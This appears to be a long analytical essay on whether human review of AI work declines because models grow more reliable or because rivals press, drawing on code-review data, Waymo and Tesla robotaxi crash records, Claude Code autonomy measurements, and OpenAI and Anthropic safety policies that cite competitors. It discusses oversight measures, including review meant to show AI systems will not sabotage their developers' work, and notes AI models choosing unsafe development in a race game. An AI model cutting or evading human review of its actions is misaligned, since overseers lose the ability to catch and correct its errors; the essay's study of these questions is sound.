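The 31.3% increase in unreviewed merges is hard to interpret because Faros AI does not give the starting share. The share could have risen from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 53%. If the figure refers to the number of unreviewed merges instead of their share, part of the increase comes from more merging. Merges per developer rose by 16.2%, so if the number of developers stayed the same, the unreviewed share would have risen by only about 13%.

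The incident figures don't fit together well. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If merges rose by 16.2%, incidents per merge should have risen by about 36%, but the reported rise is 242.7%. For both incident figures to hold for the same teams, merges would have had to fall by more than half. The measures may cover different sets of teams, or a few teams with very few merges may have pushed up the average ratio. Either way, 242.7% is a poor guide to how much riskier a typical change became.

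The average change also grew by 51.3%, and larger changes have more places to go wrong. Bugs per merged change rose by 28.7%, less than the growth in size, so bugs per line may have fallen by about 15%. Incidents per line would still have more than doubled on the 242.7% figure, but would have fallen by about 10% on the 36% figure. These are rough calculations from averages, and Faros AI says it plans to examine the effect of size in future editions. AI-assisted code could have become more reliable per line while each merge became more likely to cause problems.

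Even if incidents did rise sharply, missing reviews may not be the reason. Faros AI does not compare incidents from reviewed and unreviewed changes, and it blames code quality more than the lack of review. AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the data mostly describe developers using AI tools.

Other evidence supports only part of Faros AI's findings. He et al. also found that people reviewed a smaller share of changes at one company. But automated review spread there at the same time, and many changes that no person read would still count as reviewed under Faros AI's definition. Records from public projects conflict on whether human review is falling. None of these review rates can confirm or contradict the rise in incidents.

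Faros AI disagrees with DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, about AI's effect on quality. DORA concluded from its 2025 survey that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros AI found the same deterioration in strong and weak teams, and argues that developers feel more productive before they notice the damage. That is a fair criticism of surveys, but Faros AI's own data still lacks a comparison group.

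A firm could get a clearer answer for its own code by copying MASAI's design. It would randomly assign half of its low-risk changes to human review and half to automated checks alone, then count the incidents each half caused over the next 90 days. If 2% of 10,000 changes still had an error after the automated checks and reviewers caught 80% of those errors, about 20 errors would escape from the reviewed half and 100 from the other. If only one in ten of those caused an incident within 90 days, the firm would see about two incidents from the reviewed half and ten from the other, and would need a larger trial to measure the benefit of review precisely.

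## Incident trends and the robotaxi record

Few firms will run such a trial. Most will count their incidents instead, and if the number isn't rising, they may conclude that cutting review was safe. That conclusion holds only if the firm compares incidents with the amount of work the AI did, counts them by the same rules throughout, and waits for slow harms to appear. The AI must also have done enough work for rare disasters to have had a chance to happen.

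Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, have some of the best public records for testing this argument because American companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Robotaxis are also a clear case of reduced human review. A new service often starts with an employee in each car, called a safety monitor, who can intervene when the software makes a mistake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Tesla have both removed the safety monitor from the car.

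### What a steady count can hide

Tesla's driverless robotaxis had three reported crashes a month from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September. These figures come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), an analysis of NHTSA data by Motorhead, a critic of the company. The monthly average rose 2.5-fold, but if the cars also drove 2.5 times as far, the crash rate per mile did not change. Motorhead believes that crashes grew faster than miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that outsiders often can't check such claims because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. A steady count can also hide a rising rate. If a firm still has ten incidents a month when its AI does half as much work, its incident rate has doubled.

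Changes in reporting rules can also affect crash counts. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. At that time, NHTSA required reports of any physical contact. In June 2025 it added a damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so a fleet that drove the same way as before could have reported far fewer crashes the following month.

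Harm can also take time to appear in the record. Tesla first reported a 2 mph crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then updated the report to say that someone had gone to hospital (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). The federal figures that Motorhead analysed in late November 2026 ran only to September.

Crash counts leave out some dangerous behaviour. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating many cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. This endangers children, even though the car usually hits nobody.

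Even a steady incident rate per mile or per action doesn't show that a cut in review did no harm, because better AI can offset the incidents that less review causes.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose an AI system causes a particular harm with probability p each time it acts. The chance that it never causes the harm in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the approximate 95% upper bound on the incident rate after n trials without an incident, a result known as the rule of three.

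Suppose an agent manages customers' accounts, and the firm can accept it wiping an account at most once in a million actions. The table shows what the firm could infer from a record with no wiped accounts.

| Actions without an incident | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is ten in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 in a million | 90% |
| 100,000 | 30 in a million | 37% |
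| 300,000 | 10 in a million | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | Practically zero |

After 100,000 actions without a wiped account, the agent could easily be ten times as dangerous as the firm can accept. At 1,000 actions a day, the firm would need more than eight years to reach three million actions, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the model. The rule also assumes that the actions are independent. If one flaw can wipe many accounts on the same day, three million actions provide less evidence than three million independent trials would.

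Fatal crashes show the same problem. On surface streets in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in about 50 million miles, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still have been as high as one per 17 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars had a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Evidence about its safety therefore had to come from less serious crashes, which happen often enough to compare.

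### Waymo's record on streets and freeways

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That works out at about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. With this many crashes, chance has little effect on Waymo's rate, which has a 95% range of about 0.58 to 0.78. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures imply about 3, compared with 58 expected of human drivers.

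Waymo produced this comparison itself, so its choices are worth checking. It raised the human rate because roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, which is still large.

Teoh and colleagues did an independent comparison, although they had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and their data end in 2024. They found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were also 81% fewer injury crashes. Part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt rather than from better driving, since 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty, but that doesn't explain the lower number of crashes overall.

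The same study's estimate for Austin is very uncertain because the sample was small. It put Waymo's crash rate about 4% above that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this was based on only about 555,000 miles. Waymo had two crashes over that distance, and the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own figures, injury crashes there were 84% below the human benchmark.

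Neither comparison includes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

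Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Street service continued, and EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* that testing with trained specialists did too. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

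Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). A regulator watching only the crash rate would have seen nothing wrong, yet the DMV called the behaviour "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A fleet can have a very good average record on city streets and still have a specific fault that calls for human review in one kind of place.

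### Tesla's record with and without monitors

Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a monitor, and reported 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Gioino puts the distance at an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Fourteen crashes are too few to give a precise rate. If crashes happen independently, the long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 7.7 to 23.5 crashes, or between one per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000.

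The mileage is also uncertain. It includes only paid miles, but at least two robotaxi crashes happened with no passengers aboard. If the cars drove many unpaid miles, they crashed less often per mile than these figures suggest.

Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026. On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. In early September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel. The next day, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that NHTSA was evaluating the launch.

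Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025 in the newest federal data, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September and crashed about once per 83,000 miles, with a range from 56,000 to 130,000. These totals include cities other than Austin.

None of the 24 driverless crashes happened before May, so for more than three months Tesla could have cited a driverless record with no crashes. If its few driverless cars had covered 100,000 miles by May, they would have had a 30% chance of no crashes even at their average crash rate through September.

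### The crashes that monitors prevented

Driverless Teslas have crashed somewhat less often per mile than monitored ones. The difference could be chance, since the driverless rate could plausibly be anything from two-thirds lower to 40% higher. The result is still surprising, because removing a competent monitor should make crashes more common.

A crash with a monitor aboard is an escaped error. The count of these crashes omits those the monitor prevented, so it understates how often the software would crash alone. If monitors prevented 80% of crashes, the software alone would have had 70 instead of the 14 reported. At that rate, the same software on the same routes would have had about 175 crashes in 2 million driverless miles, not 24.

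Something in that calculation must be wrong. The monitors may have prevented few crashes. If nothing else had changed, they could have prevented at most about 30% of crashes. Tesla may also have improved the software or sent its first driverless cars to easier streets. It would help to know how often monitors intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't, but crash reports don't include this information.

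Monitors don't prevent every crash. NHTSA opened an investigation into another company, Avride, after 16 crashes, all with a monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. Avride later recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

Tesla also kept a form of human review after the monitors left. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains that Tesla's remote operators can drive a car, whereas remote staff at other companies typically advise the software. Some of the crashes happened while an operator was driving. In July 2025 one operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence after the monitor asked for help, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

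Motorhead counts five crashes with a remote operator driving, three of them since 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the operator took over. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This doesn't show how well operators drive, because nobody files a crash report when a takeover goes well.

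### Minor contacts and police reports

Gioino's article says that Tesla's robotaxis are four times worse than human drivers, comparing one crash per 57,000 miles with Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. That gap is too large to be chance, but it might come from different definitions of a crash. The 14 crashes include one in which a Tesla backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph and another with a bus while the Tesla was standing still. Few people would call the police about a pothole, but a later report concerns a car that drove over one in Dallas at about 29 mph, after which a passenger claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

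Police records aren't a fair benchmark either unless minor contacts are removed from Tesla's count. In Austin, human drivers had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets in 2024, or about 2.8 per 800,000 miles. If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to police, that would be about 3, and the monitored cars would appear to crash about as often as average drivers. But the 22% comes from other companies' reports under the old rule, which included more trivial contacts, so the right share for Tesla is probably higher.

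It makes more sense to compare robotaxis with each other, although even here the rules differ.

| Fleet | Miles | Reported crashes | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 372 | 134,000 | 121,000 to 149,000 |
| Tesla, monitor aboard, to January 2026 | About 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

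Tesla reported about 1.6 times as many crashes per driverless mile as Waymo did, even though Waymo had to report smaller contacts than Tesla. But Teoh and colleagues had removed from Waymo's total incidents off public roads and events that weren't really crashes, and nobody has done the same for Tesla's. Waymo's record is probably better, but these counts don't show by how much.

Injuries are easier to compare than contacts. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24 driverless ones. Over 2 million miles, Waymo's cars would average about 1.3 injury crashes, and human drivers in Austin about 6.5 by Waymo's benchmark. If Motorhead's one is the full count, Tesla's long-run average could plausibly be as high as 5.6 over that distance, so driverless Teslas would look safer than human drivers, contrary to Motorhead's headline. But if Tesla upgraded one more report to an injury crash, as it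 did for the July 2025 crash, that upper limit would rise to 7.2 and the difference would no longer be clear.

### Whether the removals were justified, and why Tesla made them

Waymo's results seem to justify removing the human driver on city streets. The case for doing so on freeways is much weaker, because the same kind of failure recurred after an attempted fix.

Tesla's public record in January 2026 was too short to justify removing the monitors. Even if there had been no injury crashes in 800,000 miles, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3.75 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. Those miles were also driven with monitors aboard. Tesla may have had better private evidence, such as how often monitors intervened. The results since then are mildly reassuring, but they came after the decision.

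Competition is a plausible reason for Tesla's timing. Grzelewski reports that Elon Musk had staked the company's future on AI and robotics, including the robotaxis. By February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, had just raised $16 billion and planned to enter 20 new cities that year, while Tesla wanted to enter seven new areas. Tesla's crash record did not improve just before the first removals, so a firm waiting for better public results would probably have waited longer. Five of the 14 crashes happened in December and January, when the cars drove only about an eighth of the estimated miles.

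Yet a monopolist would also want to remove the monitors. A robotaxi with an employee in it costs at least as much in wages as an ordinary taxi, so removing the employee saves the direct cost of review rather than a delay cost. Tesla also spread the change over about seven months, starting with few cars in a limited area, which kept the total harm small even if the crash rate was uncertain. Its Cybercab service in Austin at first stopped at 11 p.m., though it has since begun offering rides around the clock. Remote operators could still help a car that got stuck. If the software had improved enough, monitors would also have had less to do.

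All of this fits a cautious firm cutting an expensive form of review, but a firm hurrying to catch Waymo might take the same steps. Waymo's better record doesn't show what its motives were either, because a firm under pressure from rivals can still make a justified cut. The most useful evidence about Tesla would be the standard it set for removing monitors, and whether it relaxed that standard as Waymo expanded.

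## Whether review falls when models improve or when rivals press

Tesla's crash record had not improved just before it removed its first monitors, so competition was a more plausible reason for the timing. More generally, human review should fall after a better model arrives if reliability is the cause, and after a rival acts if competition is the cause, for example by launching a product, cutting prices or promising faster delivery.

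A careful firm would not cut review on the day a better model is released, because it first has to find out whether the model makes fewer errors on the firm's own work. By the rule given earlier, showing an error rate below 1% requires 299 checks with no errors, which would take ten working days for a team that can check 30 items a day. A firm that cuts review on release day is either trusting the developer's test results or acting for some other reason.

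A single cut in review proves little about its cause, because a new model or a rival's move has usually just happened. Suppose better models arrive every eight weeks and rivals make moves at random, once every six weeks on average. A cut on a randomly chosen day then has a 50% chance of coming within four weeks after a new model and a 49% chance of coming within four weeks after a rival's move. A new model can also count as both an improvement and a source of competitive pressure, because rivals get it too.

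The test works better when events reach firms at different times. Suppose one firm adopts a new model in March and a similar firm, delayed by a security check, adopts it in June. In April, a third company launches a competing product. If each firm cuts review when it adopts the model, the model is the more likely cause. If both cut review in April, the launch is more likely. But if the second firm cuts review in March, before it has the model, it may be reacting to how fast the first firm has become.

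### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies part of this test to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

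Anthropic reasons that if better models alone had caused this growth, the longest turns would have jumped with each new release. They grew smoothly instead, so it concludes that other things contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

Growth would also be smooth if users learned slowly that a new model was better. Suppose a release makes it safe to let the longest turns run ten minutes longer, and each week users close a fifth of the remaining gap. The longest turns would grow by two minutes in the first week and by about six in the first four. With another release every month or two, the increases would overlap and growth would look steady, even though reliability was the cause. Smooth growth is therefore evidence only against the idea that users respond to a new model at once. It is equally weak evidence about competition, because rivals' launches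 are sudden too and the study doesn't track them.

The mix of users was also changing. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although no model had become worse. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. New users can lower the figure even if nobody changes their habits. If they doubled the number of turns but never let one run for long, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, and the cut-off would drop. The cut-off could also rise if the heaviest users came to account for more of the turns.

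A user can leave Claude alone for 45 minutes and then read every line it wrote, so a long turn does not mean that nobody reviewed the work.

Automatic approval measures human review more directly. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic sees this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that the product requires manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users eventually changing their settings. A rise with experience doesn't fit the simplest version of the competitive explanation, because a rival's launch affects new and experienced users on the same day.

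The experienced users may have differed from newer users from the start, though. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who use an agent that much may never have wanted to approve each step. Newer models had also become available between their 50th session and their 750th. Anthropic could separate the effect of experience from that of better models by comparing the first 50 sessions of people who joined in October with the first 50 of people who joined in January. The two groups would be equally inexperienced but would use different models.

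Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to the shift from approving each step to observing. That is plausible, but people who approve every step can redirect Claude by refusing one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users may also have had harder tasks. Not every interruption is review, since users gave Claude missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they stepped in to inform or correct Claude in about 3% of turns.

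One result goes against the reliability explanation. Anthropic estimated that when other companies' agents ran on its models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If people matched their review to the risk of error, they would presumably be more involved in the complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. If the number of steps is the reason, the effort of review is keeping people away from the work that most needs it. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

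The best evidence that review is falling because AI is more reliable comes from Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, as judged by Claude itself, and the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. How much less review this justified depends on the initial success rate. A rise from 20% to 40% would reduce failures by only a quarter, but a rise from 45% to 90% would reduce them by four-fifths.

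Interventions may have fallen because Claude makes fewer mistakes, which would give someone watching just as closely as before fewer reasons to step in. But Anthropic also had strong competitors throughout those five months, so staff may have been hurrying. Without figures from a period or a group with less competition, the evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, people were reviewing more than they needed to, and later cuts in review might just be overdue. Anthropic bases this partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, and an agent that fails half the time needs checking. Anthropic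 also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's hours measure how long a person would take, not how long Claude runs.

A timing test also has to account for product changes. By default, Claude Code users had to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how an automated classifier can check each action instead. Human approvals could fall steeply the day a company turns this on, even without a new model or a move by a rival.

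### Safety rules that mention rivals

In their own safety rules, two leading developers have named competitors as a reason they might relax a precaution. These rules mostly concern catastrophic risks and cover much more than human review, but they show how the companies think about precautions that rivals may not take.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to AI that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under a clause added in April 2025, if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

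OpenAI's stated reason is that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk once people can get a dangerous system elsewhere, not that it would lose business. In the review model, this lowers the benefit of checking, whereas a delay cost makes checking more expensive. A developer that didn't care about market share could reason the same way. The result may still be a race, although OpenAI's last condition limits how far it can go. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a fourth releases a system rated 4. If all three followed the same clause, each could drop to just above 4 but no further, so the least careful developer's safeguards would determine how far the others could lower theirs.

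Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Its safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' systems when they judge whether the safeguards for a release are good enough. OpenAI may also have changed its practice before it changed the rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4's release.

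Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development or deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

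The new policy affects human review directly. Anthropic lists code review among the measures a developer will probably need in order to show that its AI systems won't sabotage its work, but as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. For AI that can automate much of a research team's work, Anthropic commits to keeping records of all critical development activity and using AI to search them for problems.

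Anthropic says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected pressure from rivals, before any particular rival had forced it to choose. Checking whether cuts in review follow rivals' moves would miss a change like this, even though Anthropic named competition as a cause.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, but also tests that could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". A company without rivals would also have had trouble with the tests and the security standard. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* put more weight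 on rivals, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they note that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

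They explain that the starting point did change. Under the old rule, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules have much the same result when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing. When it doesn't know, safeguards stay strong under the old rule and weak under the new one. Outsiders usually can't see how much a firm reviews, so the starting point could matter a lot for human review.

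The documents are fairly good evidence that both companies expect competition to limit their precautions. Blaming rivals is convenient because it makes a weaker commitment look unavoidable, but it is also awkward for a safety-minded company to admit that rivals influence its precautions. A company that only wanted to look good could have said that its models no longer needed the precaution, and neither company said that. The documents are much weaker evidence about why either company reviewed less in any particular month.

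The companies' next actions could show whether they meant what they said about competition. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published after three smaller revisions, still contains an appendix of commitments about competitors. In it, Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic gained such a lead and did not delay, competition would look like an excuse. However, Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead, and it defines "highly capable" so strictly that the promise may never apply.

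Lobbying offers another test, because a company kept from reviewing more only by its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, from September 2026, reports that AI executives and researchers are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. It also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company could oppose a particular bill for other reasons, such as that it would bind only some of its competitors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar objection to any American pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Under a national rule, American firms would no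 longer lose ground to each other by delaying, but they could still lose ground to firms abroad.

### Car inspections, credit ratings and protein structures

A comparison test uses places where competition varies but the reliability of the thing being checked does not, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. Economists have run such tests in other fields.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) has the clearest design. It studies private garages in New York that the state licenses to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. How much a car pollutes doesn't depend on how many garages are nearby, so if garages with more rivals pass more cars of the same kind, competition is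 the likely reason.

The researchers used 28 million tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they controlled for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and area. About 7% of cars fail, so with one more rival, roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

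Garages close together might also be more lenient because they learn tricks from one another or serve a different kind of car. To check, the researchers looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility. These facilities had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages, and a larger effect on garages that had recently entered the market.

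The effect is much larger in credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of the study period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in one group of transport companies.

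The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share, and those ratings predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The older agencies still rated practically every bond that Fitch rated so, in the terms used for AI, the review rate stayed near 100% while the quality of review fell.

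Becker and Milbourn had to rule out the possibility that Fitch grew in industries where defaults were hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so the risk had not become harder to judge. They also predicted Fitch's share in each industry from its 1995 share, since Fitch tended to grow fastest where it had started small, and later changes in ratings could not have affected that prediction.

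Neither study involves a delay cost. The car owner and the company issuing a bond both pay for the check and want a favorable result, whereas someone who buys software normally wants it to work. The closest parallel in AI is an outside auditor paid by the developer whose system it inspects. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation applies more widely, though. An agency spends money on accurate ratings now to build a reputation that raises its profits later, so the reputation is worth less when competition reduces those profits. A software firm that expects rivals to reduce its profits would likewise have less reason to protect its reputation by reviewing carefully.

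Speed matters more directly in science, where the first team to publish gets most of the credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races to work out the structures of proteins. They found that the most promising structures attracted the most rivals, and that scientists finished work on them faster and to a lower standard. The pressure on these scientists is closer to the pressure on a firm that skips review to ship sooner.

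These studies make it credible that competition can weaken checking without any change in what is being checked. The effect sizes differ greatly across the studies and don't carry over to AI.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 participants, playing in pairs, behaved in a simplified race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

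*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) sets out the payoffs of the same game in full. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 points, and tied players share it. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers keep what they earned during the game.

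A sensible player's choices depend a good deal on the payoffs. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a player who always makes the same choice can expect to earn the following points.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

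When the maximum risk is 10%, always choosing Unsafe gives a higher payoff than always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does better by matching the rival, and both do best when both choose Safe. These two cases resemble the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and restraint are both stable.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and whether people who dislike risk would choose Safe more often, but they found no significant evidence of either. The similar results at 60% and 90% are less surprising because matching the rival is the better policy in both cases.

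They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 later choices. Most consistently, people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The estimates imply that if a player was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65% after the opponent chose Unsafe. People may have followed their opponents because they were afraid of losing, but copying an Unsafe opponent also made financial sense.

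The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind took more risks. Being one step further ahead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were further ahead. Because the researchers chose these analyses after their planned tests had failed, confirming the effect of falling behind would require repeating the experiment.

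The experiment also doesn't show that competition makes people less careful, because every pair competed under the same rules. Testing this would require a comparison group of players who developed their AI alone, with the same rewards for speed and the same risk of a setback.

Pham and colleagues varied the number of competitors from two to five, but their players were AI models. The effect of adding players differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules yet lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and rewording the same game could change what they did. Their choices are weak evidence of how firms would respond to another rival.

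### A comparison study of AI review

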